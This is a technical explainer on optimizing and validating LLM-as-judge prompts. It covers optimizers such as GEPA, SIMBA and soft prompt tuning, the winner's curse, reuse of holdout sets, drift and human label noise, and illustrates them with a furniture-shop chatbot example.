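In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GEPA on judges that look for mistakes in the records of AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks. Each judge covers one kind of mistake, such as a bad plan or faulty tool use. The researchers compared a general prompt, the same prompt with hand-written instructions and examples for the particular agent, and a version tuned by GEPA.

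With the general prompt, the judge of logical consistency found 57.9% of the errors that people had marked in 59 test records. It found 83.6% with the hand-written additions and 88.8% after GEPA. For planning errors, the figures were 33.3%, 52.4% and 76.2%, but these are less certain because the records contained only 14 such errors, of which the judge found about 5, then 7, then 11. On a separate set of coding agents, GEPA used only 15 training records and raised the share of logical errors found in 16 new records from 49.8% to 83.1%.

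These figures measure only how many known errors the judge found, and a judge that flagged everything would find them all. The absolute numbers also depend on who checks the judge's output. For one judge with an unchanged prompt, human reviewers counted 96.9% of errors as found, while the language model used for counting in the GEPA comparison counted 78.6%. This discrepancy matters less for comparing prompts, because the same model did the counting for all of them.

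GEPA can also improve the measure it optimizes at the expense of another. On the coding records, agreement between repeated runs of the tool-use judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.83 to 0.54 after GEPA. Jia and colleagues then ran a second optimizer that rewarded consistent scores, and alpha rose to 0.74.

GEPA did little for smaller judges in *AltRA-Test*. Omar and colleagues tried it on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and measured alpha in groups where the judge had replaced one human rater. On hate speech, GEPA raised alpha by 0.05 or 0.06 for three models and not at all for the other three, while worked examples raised it by 0.08 to 0.16 for all six. On a second dataset, GEPA changed alpha by at most 0.04 for any model. Small models may struggle to apply the longer, more detailed instructions that GEPA writes.

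### One criterion at a time

Rewriting from feedback works less well when one prompt covers several criteria. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, tuned judges to score news summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. In their program, which is based on the TextGrad optimizer, one model criticizes each wrong score, a second turns the criticisms into suggested edits, and a third rewrites the instructions. They varied which of these models handled the four criteria separately and which handled them together.

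In 6 of 10 set-ups, no rewrite beat the first prompt, which contained little more than an instruction to rate from 1 to 5. The clearest gain came from tuning and running a separate prompt for each criterion and accepting a rewrite only if it did no worse on validation data. This raised the average rank correlation from 0.274 to 0.305.

Tuning a judge prompt for several criteria at once seems to cause two problems. When one model had to suggest edits for all four criteria together, its advice became generic, and another model's average rating of how closely the advice focused on a single criterion fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. Good instructions can also interfere with each other in the same prompt. Darshan and Divekar combined the best separately tuned instruction for each criterion into one prompt, and the average correlation fell from 0.305 to 0.220, even though they had used the test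 results to pick the instructions.

The judge in these tests was Qwen3 8B. Stronger models gained more from tuning, but tuning one criterion at a time still worked best. The furniture shop's prompt has only two criteria, but a separate judge for each would be worth trying.

### SIMBA and the search for worked examples

SIMBA, an optimizer in the open-source toolkit DSPy, also keeps a group of prompts and tests them on small batches. At each step, it looks at how the judge handled earlier items and either adds a rule to a prompt or changes the prompt's worked examples. Kleinkop and colleagues tested SIMBA on shopping conversations partly because it had slightly outperformed GEPA on medical images. Neither optimizer was reliably better once the conversations changed.

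Other programs leave the instructions unchanged and search only for examples. The shop could choose 5 examples from its 120 training answers in about 191 million ways. Kleinkop and colleagues used two methods to search among so many possible sets.

Simulated annealing adds, removes or replaces one example at a time. It keeps any change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, so that the search doesn't get stuck. In the standard version, the probability of keeping a change that lowers the score by $\Delta$ points is $e^{-\Delta/T}$, and the program gradually lowers $T$. A change that lowers the score by 2 points has a 61% chance of being kept when $T$ is 4 and a 2% chance when $T$ is 0.5.

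The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator divides the sets it has tried into a better group and a worse group and models each separately. It then proposes a set that resembles the better group much more than the worse one. If the mattress answer appears in most of the better sets and few of the worse ones, the program will use it more often.

Sometimes no search is necessary. The program in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* places labelled examples in the prompt. It had 20 examples to draw on and only 10 items for checking the result, so its gain in agreement with human labels is very uncertain.

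Examples can also make a judge worse. In *Auto-Prompt Ensemble for LLM Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that adding examples lowered GPT-4o's agreement with human preferences on the Reward Bench benchmark from 87.2% to 82.0%. Their method keeps many criteria instead of choosing one best prompt. GPT-4o disagreed with the human label on 92 of 500 training pairs, and a model proposed a criterion that might correct each of these verdicts. After filtering, the program kept the 16 criteria that corrected the most verdicts.

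Each criterion then votes on which answer is better. The votes overrule the judge's original verdict only if the margin is large enough, at least 11 to 5 with 16 votes. Agreement on Reward Bench rose to 90.5%. Without the required margin, it was 86.8%, slightly below the original judge's. This drop makes sense because the program had ranked the criteria only on cases the judge got wrong, so it hadn't measured how many correct verdicts they would overturn. Each comparison can need 17 judgments instead of one.

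### Choosing which items people label

For many developers, human labels cost more than judge calls. Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, start with no labels and ask people to label only the items likely to be most useful. In each round, the program solves

$$\max_w \; \lambda \sum_x w_x U(x) + (1-\lambda) H(w) \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_x w_x \le k, \quad 0 \le w_x \le 1$$

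Here $w_x$ is the weight on item $x$, $k$ is the number of items people can label in that round, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between uncertainty and variety. $U(x)$ measures how unsure the judge is about item $x$. It is the sum of two variances in the judge's scores, one across four levels of randomness and one across five paraphrases of the item. $H(w)$ measures variety and is highest when the chosen items are spread evenly across groups of similar texts. The full version also sets minimum levels for both. People label the $k$ items with the largest weights, one model comments on the judge's mistakes, and another rewrites the prompt.

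Zhen and colleagues tested this on SummEval and on replies from a health-coaching chatbot. After people had labelled 16% of the training items, the judge's error was about as low as it was with 32% to 50% labelled when the items were chosen in other ways. On the furniture shop's 120 training answers, that would mean 19 labels instead of 38 to 60. The advantage shrank in later rounds, and some prompts began to overfit, so the researchers recommend stopping early.

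The method can miss errors that the judge makes without any sign of doubt. The shop's first judge may have passed hinted exceptions this way every time. Such answers would get a low $U(x)$, and the program would pick them only for variety. The shop should draw its test labels at random, because a sample full of doubtful cases would make the judge look worse than it is on ordinary answers.

### Searching over the model and its settings

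The best prompt depends on the model that runs it, so it can make sense to choose both together. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) combines 80 prompts with seven open models, four levels of randomness, and the option of judging each pair of answers in both orders, which gives 4,480 possible judges.

The search eliminates judges in three stages. All 4,480 judges grade 400 pairs of answers, the best 1,200 grade 1,200 pairs, and the best 400 of those grade all 3,548. At each stage, the program ranks the judges on both agreement with people and cost, so a cheap judge can advance if no other judge is both cheaper and more accurate. The whole search takes about 4.7 million judgments, compared with 15.9 million if every judge graded every pair.

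The tournament accounts for only a factor of about three in the thousandfold saving in the paper's title. Salinas and colleagues estimate that their search costs $2,000, while testing the same number of judges the way two popular benchmarks do would cost $2 million. Those benchmarks have a judge rank a set of models and compare the ranking with one based on human votes. Salinas and colleagues instead compare individual verdicts with human labels, which takes far fewer judgments to separate good judges from bad ones, and they use cheaper models.

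On 3,000 new pairs, their best large judge agreed with people 49% of the time. GPT-4o mini with the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark reached 50% but cost two and a half times as much. Both figures look low partly because the judges also had to predict ties. Always choosing the longer answer reached 42%.

Some settings did well across models. Scoring each answer from 0 to 10 worked better than naming the winner, and judging in both orders helped, while asking for an explanation did not. The 80 prompts ranked similarly on the three largest models, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.94, but the correlations between those models and the 7-billion-weight Qwen model were only 0.65 to 0.69. Searching on a smaller model can save money, but a model much smaller than the final judge is therefore a poor substitute. These models are now old, and Salinas and colleagues expect that models with new abilities,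 such as built-in reasoning, could change the results.

### Trained vectors instead of words

If a developer has access to a model's weights, a gradient becomes available after all. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. Janusko and colleagues place 32 extra vectors in front of the judge prompt and train the numbers in them directly, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The method, called soft prompt tuning, adjusts the vectors to make the human score more probable:

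$$\text{loss}(Z) = -\log \Pr(s \mid Z, x)$$

$Z$ is the set of trained vectors, $x$ is the prompt with the item, and $s$ is the rounded average of three raters' scores. Training lowers the loss, which is small when the model gives the human score a high probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, training adjusts the roughly 131,000 numbers in $Z$ instead of the model's 8 billion parameters.

The researchers trained on 9,615 replies from the shopping chatbot and tested on the same 1,941 replies they had used to compare the guideline with the short rubric. Adding vectors to the short rubric improved Krippendorff's alpha for all four models on all three qualities. For the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, alpha rose from −0.762 to 0.746 on bias and from −0.754 to 0.735 on toxicity. With vectors, Qwen 3.5 9B beat two commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on every quality.

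These gains come partly from weak starting points, since the short rubric is easy to misread and the commercial models received it without training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the raters' guideline had already raised alpha on toxicity from below zero to 0.644, and trained vectors reached 0.752 on average. Clearer wording therefore provided most of the improvement, though the vectors still added a useful amount. Janusko and colleagues also tried two ways of starting the training and reported the better one on the test set, which slightly inflates the main results.

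Qwen 3.5 9B did slightly better with the vectors alone than with the rubric added, although part of this may come from forcing the model to choose one of the five scores. Llama 3.1 8B did worse without the rubric, and its alpha on toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583. The toxicity vectors also helped on ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about social groups, where Qwen 3.5 9B reached an alpha of 0.619, so they encode more than how often raters of the shopping chatbot used each score.

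It is hard to tell exactly what the vectors encode because they don't correspond to words. Janusko and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate knowledge of the task from the direction of the scale or the raters' particular habits. Suppose the furniture shop's agents had failed many answers for giving the correct €49 delivery fee, and the shop trained vectors on labels that included these. The judge might learn to reject that fee, and nobody could find the mistake by reading the vectors. But anyone who knows the policy pages would notice a sentence in a written prompt that allowed only a €39 fee, or an instruction to score high when in doubt.

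The shop could also no longer fix the judge by editing a sentence. To add a rule about rounded delivery times, it would have to relabel answers and train again, or add the rule in words and check that the old vectors don't override it. It would need far more than its 400 labels to match the amount of data in the study. And if it replaced the judge model, it would probably have to start over, whereas it could at least try a written prompt on the new model.

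## Does the agreement reached in tuning hold on new cases?

The furniture shop's chosen prompt matched 88% of the validation labels but 85% of the test labels. A small drop like this is normal, even if every sentence in the prompt is a good idea, because it comes partly from luck in choosing the prompt.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose the shop writes 40 prompts, each of which would match the agents on exactly 80% of all the answers the chatbot will ever give. On a sample of 100 labelled answers, each prompt's score will miss 80% by some amount. The typical size of this miss is the standard error:

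$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

Here $a$ is the true agreement and $n$ is the number of labels. One prompt might score 77% and another 83%. If the 40 errors are independent, the best score will on average be about

$$80\% + 2.16 \times 4\% \approx 88.6\%$$

where 2.16 is the average value of the largest of 40 draws from a standard normal distribution. The shop would see a gain of nearly 9 points, although no prompt is better than any other. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

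The real inflation is usually smaller because the errors in the prompts' scores aren't independent. All 40 prompts grade the same 100 answers, so a sample with many easy answers raises every prompt's score without helping any one of them win. Many of the prompts are also rewrites of each other, so they mostly get the same answers right. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.75, it would be 4.3 points instead of 8.6.

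Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this overlap by having language models rewrite their own instructions for sorting texts and solving math problems. Only about 44% to 60% of the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite, and the other rewrites of the same prompt shared the rest.

Some prompts really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. In Hu and Tang's model, the expected excess is

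$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K, \qquad \sigma^2 = s^2 + e^2, \qquad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $s$ is the spread of the prompts' true quality, $e$ is the spread of their separate errors, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected largest of $K$ normal draws (1.03 for 4 prompts, 1.77 for 16, 2.16 for 40). If the shop's 40 prompts average 80% and both spreads are 4 points, the winner will score about 92% on the validation labels and about 86% on new answers. Tuning has then gained 6 points, but the validation score suggests 12.

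### How many labels are enough?

| Labels | Standard error at 80% agreement | Rough 95% interval | Expected excess of the best of 40 equal, independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 points | ± 14 points | 16 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | ± 8 points | 8.6 points |
| 300 | 2.3 points | ± 4.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | ± 2.5 points | 2.7 points |

The last column is somewhat too high for 30 labels, because no prompt can score above 100%. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. The excess grows slowly with the number of prompts, about doubling from 4 prompts to 40.

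These figures are for raw agreement. The miss rate is much less certain because it is calculated from only the bad answers. If 24 of the shop's 160 test answers are bad, a miss rate of 20% has a standard error of about 8 points, compared with 2.8 points for the raw agreement of 85%.

Comparing two prompts on the same answers is more precise than comparing scores from different samples, because only the answers they grade differently affect the result. Suppose adding a sentence to the prompt changes 12 of the judge's 120 validation grades, correcting 8 and making 4 wrong. The gain is 3.3 percentage points with a standard error of 2.9, so the sentence may well have had no effect on agreement.

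A very small validation set can fail to separate prompts that differ a lot. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tuned prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim. Two of them each got 16 of 24 development items right, but their scores differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out items. With 24 items, the standard error of each score is nearly 10 points.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends using 10–20% of the labels to write prompts (the training set), 40–60% to choose among them (the validation set) and 20–30% for the final test. The developer should finalize the candidate prompts before scoring them on the validation set and not change them afterwards. The shop used 30%, 30% and 40%. Moving some training labels into the validation set would make its choice of prompt more reliable, but would leave the agents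 fewer mismatches to read. It probably shouldn't take labels from the test set, whose standard error is already almost 3 points.

### How large the inflation is in practice

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) simulated what GEPA's results would look like if none of its prompts were better than the original. On 100 validation items, the best of nine prompts typically appeared to gain 2.6 points, and in 5% of simulations the apparent gain exceeded 4.6 points. A 3-point gain under these conditions is therefore little evidence of an improvement.

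Larger gains usually shrink on new cases but don't vanish. Across 17 edited prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), average accuracy rose by 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation items, 9 also improved on test items and 3 got worse.

Hu and Tang found much larger gaps with very small validation sets. They ran GEPA on two tasks, sorting questions by the kind of answer they need and bank customers' messages by what the customer wants, and scored the results on 600 new items. When GEPA started from a prompt that was already good and used 16 validation items, the reported gains were 25 points on both tasks, but the gains on the new items were only 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 validation items, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the gains on the new items were 0.8 and 1.9. These tasks have fixed correct answers,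 so the figures may not carry over exactly to judges, but the cause is the same.

A search can choose a good prompt even when that prompt's score is inflated. GEPA's real gains from a weak starting prompt were about as large with 16 validation items as with 256, because scoring each prompt on fewer items let it try far more prompts. MIPROv2 tried a similar set of instructions in both cases, and the larger validation set led to better prompts on one task (a real gain of 11.4 points instead of 5.8). A developer who has only a small validation set may still find a good prompt, but needs other labels to find out how good it is.

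Hu and Tang scored the original and final prompts on 64 items that the search had never used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. A developer would need a few hundred such items to measure a gain of only a few points. A stricter rule for accepting edits, which required each change to pass a significance test, worked less well. It reduced two models' real improvement on the question-sorting task by 7 and 12 points.

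A prompt can also overfit by containing the answers. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes edits that amount to a memorized answer key, and uses different topics for tuning and testing so that these edits don't help on the test. The shop should check its prompt for text that comes from the labelled answers. It should also keep related answers together when it splits its labels. For example, if ten customers ask about the same late sofa, all ten answers should go in the same set.

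### How a test set wears out

Suppose the shop's prompt scores 85% on the test labels, and the manager asks for 90%. The prompt's author adds a sentence, and the score drops to 84%. The author removes the sentence, tries another, gets 86% and keeps it. Nobody has read the test answers, but the author has used the test scores to choose the wording. After 40 such attempts, the test set has become a second validation set, and its best score is too high for the same reason.

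Repeatedly testing on the same labelled cases can overstate accuracy more than choosing the best of many prompts does, because each result also guides the next attempt. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave 20,000 items random labels and 10,000 random attributes, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They then split the items equally into a training set and a holdout (a set kept back for testing), selected attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into one classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout. With 10,000 holdout items, the best of 40 independent guesses would reach only about 51%.

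This procedure extracted far more information from the holdout than a person editing a judge prompt would. It is more like an optimizer that tests hundreds of rules on the same labels and combines those that seem to help.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which puts a program between the developer and the holdout. For a judge prompt, it would work like this:

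1. The developer submits a prompt, and the program calculates its agreement on the training labels and on the holdout labels.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns only the training score. The developer learns that the prompt hasn't overfitted much, but almost nothing else about the holdout.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget. The threshold is slightly random too.
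4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a prompt scores 90% in training and 88% on the holdout, the program returns 90%. If the next prompt scores 95% and 86%, the program might return 87%, and the developer knows that the last edit fitted the training labels too closely.

The noise hides the influence of any single label, so later prompts can't gradually adapt to the holdout. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that the number of overfitting prompts the program can check grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size. The program can check far more prompts that don't overfit.

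The difficulty for a judge prompt is getting enough labels. By the formula in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, guaranteeing 40 answers to within 10 points with 95% confidence would take about 1.2 million holdout labels, even with the smallest possible budget. They note that their experiment used looser settings than the proof needs, but it still had 10,000 holdout items. With the shop's 160 test labels, chance could often push the two scores more than 4 points apart, so the threshold would have to be wide enough to hide most of the overfitting the shop cares about.

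### Fresh labels and cross-validation

For most judge prompts, fresh labels are the better choice because they need no special assumptions and are quick to collect. If a support agent can grade one answer a minute, 160 new labels take less than three hours. The shop can then move the old test labels into its training or validation set. It should still limit how many fresh tests it runs, because repeating them until the result looks good would also inflate the final score.

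Cross-validation splits the labels into several parts and tests on each part in turn. This is useful for a model that learns from the labels, because the model is retrained each time without the part it will be tested on. *A Methodological Guide* points out that cross-validation does little for a finished prompt. The prompt gives the same grades however the labels are split, so averaging over the parts just gives its score on the whole set. Dwork and colleagues say cross-validation wouldn't have prevented the overfitting in their experiment either.

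A developer can estimate how well the tuning process works on new items by repeating the whole process for each split, as the Databricks team did with its 50 notebooks. This doesn't measure how well any particular prompt works, because each split produces a different one. Repeating the process is practical only when a program does the tuning, since a person would remember the answers they had already read. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) develops a related method, SIREN, for estimating how well a whole search procedure will do on new data when the search has reused benchmark items.

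### One prompt and five judges

On the 108 held-out items, Kochelka and colleagues ran the prompt with the judge they had used for tuning and with alternatives. The measure is kappa with quadratic weights, on faithfulness scores from 1 to 5:

| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning items | Kappa, 108 held-out items | Exact matches, tuning | Exact matches, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (low reasoning effort) | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
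| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (low) | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (used for tuning) | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

Only DeepSeek's agreement clearly fell, so the held-out items weren't harder for judges in general and the labels hadn't become less consistent. The researchers may have overfitted the prompt to the tuning items, correcting DeepSeek's mistakes there without making it better at the task. The final prompt contains eight worked examples and many narrow rules. In one example, the correct verdict is to accept a sentence that calls a woman someone's brother, because it matches the supplied facts.

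The judge model's weakness is also part of the explanation. DeepSeek did worst even on the items used for tuning, and a model that applies a long prompt unreliably will do badly on any sample. But weakness alone would explain low scores on both the tuning items and the new ones, not the drop from one to the other. Variation between runs doesn't explain the drop either, since two more runs on the tuning items gave kappas of 0.592 and 0.568.

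The small test set makes the result less certain. DeepSeek's exact matches fell by 6.7 points, with a standard error of about 5.3, so that drop could easily be chance. The fall in kappa is less likely to be chance. Treating weighted kappa roughly like a correlation gives a 95% interval for the fall of about 0.03 to 0.38. But quadratic weights make kappa very sensitive to large disagreements. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5, each additional item among the 108 that gets a 1 from one rater and a 5 from the other lowers kappa by about 0.03, so six such items would account for the whole fall.

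The researchers' sampling could also have hurt DeepSeek's results in particular. They used DeepSeek's scores from an early prompt to find a mix of good and bad outputs, aiming for equal numbers scored 1, 2 to 4, and 5. Some combinations of model and language had too few outputs scored 1, so only 66 of the 540 tuning items came from that group instead of 180. The held-out set needed just one item from each combination, so it may have come closer to equal numbers. If so, it would contain a larger share of outputs that DeepSeek had scored 1, including some it had wrongly marked down.

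Running the first, untuned prompt on both sets would help separate these explanations. If DeepSeek's kappa fell just as much with that prompt, the cause would be the samples, not the tuning. Overfitting is the most likely single explanation, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. Choosing Kimi was sensible either way, and it mattered because DeepSeek's scores would have changed the study's conclusion.

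The table also suggests that a prompt tuned for one judge model can work well on another. All four alternatives did much better with the prompt than the model it was written for. They are probably stronger judges, though, and a prompt tuned for each of them might have done better still. The same edit can affect two models very differently. When Kochelka and colleagues added one line labelling the supplied facts as true, altered or fictional, DeepSeek's kappa on the tuning items fell from 0.592 to 0.499, while Kimi's barely changed (0.717 to 0.709). If the shop replaces its judge model, it should therefore run its best few prompts on the new model rather than assume the old winner is still the best.

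### A gain measured on ten items

Held-out items don't help much if there are very few of them. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, for example, measured the gain from its worked examples on only 10 items. The judge gave each item a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four qualities, for 40 scores in total. The rise from 0.80 to 0.86 is equal to a net improvement of half a point on five of those scores.

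Two other features of the study make the result less independent than it looks. The researchers had already chosen Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge because it agreed best with people on all 30 items, including the 10 later used for testing. They had also drawn the 30 questions from a set of 20 original questions and four rewordings of each, so some of the test questions were probably rewordings of questions in the prompt. Even with about ten times as many held-out items, Kochelka and colleagues could detect only a large fall in agreement.

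### When the items change

A fresh random test shows how well a judge works on the kind of items in the sample, but not what happens when the items change. Kleinkop and colleagues studied drift, the loss of agreement that can follow such a change, by running judges through streams of 500 chatbot turns. The untuned prompt asked for a bias score from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the average distance between the judge's scores and the human scores. They compared this prompt with prompts that five optimizers revised during the stream: GEPA, SIMBA, the program that rewrites the criteria, and the two searches for worked examples. They also tested combinations of these optimizers.

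The optimizers ran after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, and could use only the turns up to that point. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores in three ways, which they called Low-First, Split and Easy. The table shows how much tuning reduced the error compared with the untuned prompt, with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge. A negative figure means that tuning made the judge worse.

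| Program and stream | Just before the change | Just after | After the next tuning | After the last tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten criteria, Low-First | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| Rewritten criteria, Split | 55% | −78% | −106% | 36% |
| Rewritten criteria, Easy | 1% | 27% | 24% | 31% |
| GEPA, then worked examples, Low-First | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| GEPA, then worked examples, Split | 57% | 14% | 24% | 19% |

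The swing from 58% better to 12% worse somewhat overstates how much the tuned prompt deteriorated. It did get much worse, with its error rising from 0.37 to 0.66 points, but the untuned prompt's error also fell, from roughly 0.9 to 0.6, because the new mix happened to suit it.

On the Split streams, the first tuning after the change raised the error from 1.10 to 1.33 points, probably because of the data it used. At turn 265, the program wrote new criteria using turns 164 to 265, half of which came from before the change. It then chose among them using turns 96 to 163, which all came from before the change. It also compared 13 prompts on only 16 turns, so the winning prompt could easily have scored best partly by chance (the winner's curse). By the last tuning, most of the data came from after the change, and the error fell to 0.44 points.

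Kleinkop and colleagues suspect overfitting to the earlier turns but say the experiment doesn't prove it. Worked examples again made the judge steadier, perhaps because they show it a range of cases without stating a general rule. But the mix of labels in the examples matters. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, examples that were mostly acceptances pushed the judge's acceptance rate 20 and 30 points above the human raters' on two datasets, while examples that were mostly rejections had no comparable effect. If the shop picks its examples from a month when nearly every answer passed, it should balance passes and failures.

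Which program works best also depends on the judge model. Kleinkop and colleagues compared 23 versions of their programs on streams without a sudden change. Only two of them had one of the best trade-offs between error and cost for both GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4.

The study has important limits. It used one dataset, two judge models and three runs for each type of stream. The researchers created the change themselves by rearranging the scores, and the standards for a good reply stayed the same. Every turn came with human scores immediately, whereas a company would normally have labels for only a small share of its conversations and would get them later.

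### When to retune

Kleinkop and colleagues also tried retuning whenever the average error over recent turns reached a limit. On the Low-First streams, the most responsive setting used the last 20 turns and a limit of 0.4 points. Its overall error for rewritten criteria was 0.47, compared with 0.53 for the fixed schedule. For GEPA, its error was 0.49, while the paper gives both 0.55 and 0.59 for the schedule. A limit of 0.6 over 50 turns gave an error of 0.56 for rewritten criteria, which was no better than the schedule, and 0.54 for GEPA.

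With the responsive setting, the shop would often pay for new prompts it didn't need, each chosen on very little data. The rewritten criteria had an error of 0.37 even when they were working well, so the average of 20 turns would often exceed 0.4 by chance.

The shop should respond to some changes before agreement falls. If it changes its guideline, it should revise the prompt and the affected labels at once. If it changes the judge model, it should run the new model on labelled answers before using it. Changes in the customers' questions or the chatbot's answers are harder to notice, so the shop needs a regular random sample, like those at Microsoft and Netflix.

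Suppose the agents label 100 random answers a week, and the judge normally matches 85 of their labels. An alarm set at 77 matches or fewer would go off by chance in about 2% of weeks. It would catch a fall to 75% agreement in about 70% of weeks, but a fall to 80% in only about a quarter of weeks. Combining several weeks of labels would reveal smaller falls, though more slowly.

After an alarm, the agents should read the new mismatches before anyone rewrites the prompt, since the labels or the guideline may be wrong. If the prompt needs to change, the shop should compare candidates mainly on recent answers and check that they still handle the older cases that matter. The candidates should include the current prompt and the original untuned one. On the Split streams, going back to the untuned prompt after the change would have cut the error roughly in half.

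## What do random errors in the human labels do to a tuned judge?

Even careful raters sometimes misread an answer or click the wrong button. These random errors make a good judge look worse than it is. They can also make the judge itself worse if the person or program tuning the prompt writes rules to explain them.

### How errors lower the score

Suppose every answer has one correct grade, pass or fail. The judge gives the correct grade with probability $a$, the human label is wrong with probability $e$, and the judge's errors are independent of the rater's. The judge and the label match when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured agreement is

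$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

If there are two possible labels, errors are independent, and 10% of the human labels are wrong, a perfect judge agrees with 90% of the labels. Two raters who are each wrong 10% of the time agree with each other on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. A judge that is right 95% of the time agrees with the labels on 86% of answers, more than the two raters agree with each other. Under these assumptions, a judge agrees with the labels more often than a second rater would whenever it makes fewer errors than that rater.

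The formula also works in reverse. If two equally reliable raters agree on a share $h$ of the answers, then

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2h-1}}{2}, \qquad a = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}$$

In the original MT-Bench study, two raters agreed 81% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with a rater 85% of the time, leaving out ties. By these formulas, the raters were wrong about 11% of the time and GPT-4 about 6%. The estimate for GPT-4 is probably too low, because some comparisons had no correct answer and the same answers may have misled both GPT-4 and the raters.

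Shared errors can change the agreement score a lot. When the judge is right 95% of the time and the labels are right 90% of the time, they agree on 95% of answers if all the judge's errors fall on answers that the rater also got wrong, and on 85% if none do.

Random errors distort the measured miss rate most when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of the furniture chatbot's next 1,000 answers are bad, and an agent mislabels 10% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. The agent labels 90 bad answers and 90 good ones FAIL, so half of the FAIL labels are wrong. A perfect judge would appear to miss 50% of failures, and its kappa would be only 0.59. Real raters probably make fewer errors on obviously good answers, but even a 2% error rate on good answers would add 18 false FAIL labels.

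Errors also make it harder to tell two judges apart. By the formula, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by $1-2e$. Dorner and Hardt (2024) derive the same factor in *Don't Label Twice* for comparing any two programs that sort items into two classes. Suppose one prompt is right on 90% of answers and another on 86%, and they give different grades on 12%. With perfect labels, it takes about 300 answers for the gap to reach twice its standard error. With 10% label errors, the measured gap shrinks to 3.2 points and it takes about 470 answers. With 20% errors, it takes more than 800.

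### How errors get into the prompt

In the test set, random errors lower the score but can't affect the prompt, as long as nobody tunes to the result. In the validation set, they make the choice among prompts less reliable. In the training set, an error can become a rule in the prompt, because the optimizer generates explanations for mismatches between the judge's labels and the human ones.

This problem gets worse as the judge improves. The table assumes that 10% of the labels are wrong, independently of the judge's errors:

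| Judge's true accuracy | Measured agreement | Judge errors among the mismatches, per 100 answers | Label errors among the mismatches, per 100 answers | Share of mismatches due to label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 27 | 7 | 21% |
| 80% | 74% | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 95% | 86% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 68% |
| 100% | 90% | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The first round of tuning is based mostly on the judge's real mistakes, but later rounds may be based mostly on wrong labels. This is a reason to stop early, even if the training score is still rising.

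Suppose the furniture shop saves time by having only one agent label each new training answer. A customer asks whether a table comes in oak, and the chatbot correctly replies that it comes in oak and walnut. The agent means to pass the answer but clicks FAIL. The optimizer sees a failed answer with no obvious fault, notices that the customer never asked about walnut, and adds a sentence to the prompt:

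> Fail an answer that includes information the customer did not ask for.

If 3% of the chatbot's answers are good but include something extra, the new rule will wrongly fail three or four of the 120 validation answers, which should count against it. But optimizers often change several things at once. If the same rewrite adds a good rule that corrects six other grades, the new prompt still scores higher than the old one, and the shop keeps both rules.

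### What experiments show

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have added errors to human labels before tuning a written judge prompt. Research on "prompt learning" with noisy labels, such as *Seeing is Believing* (2026), mostly concerns trained vectors for models that process images and text.

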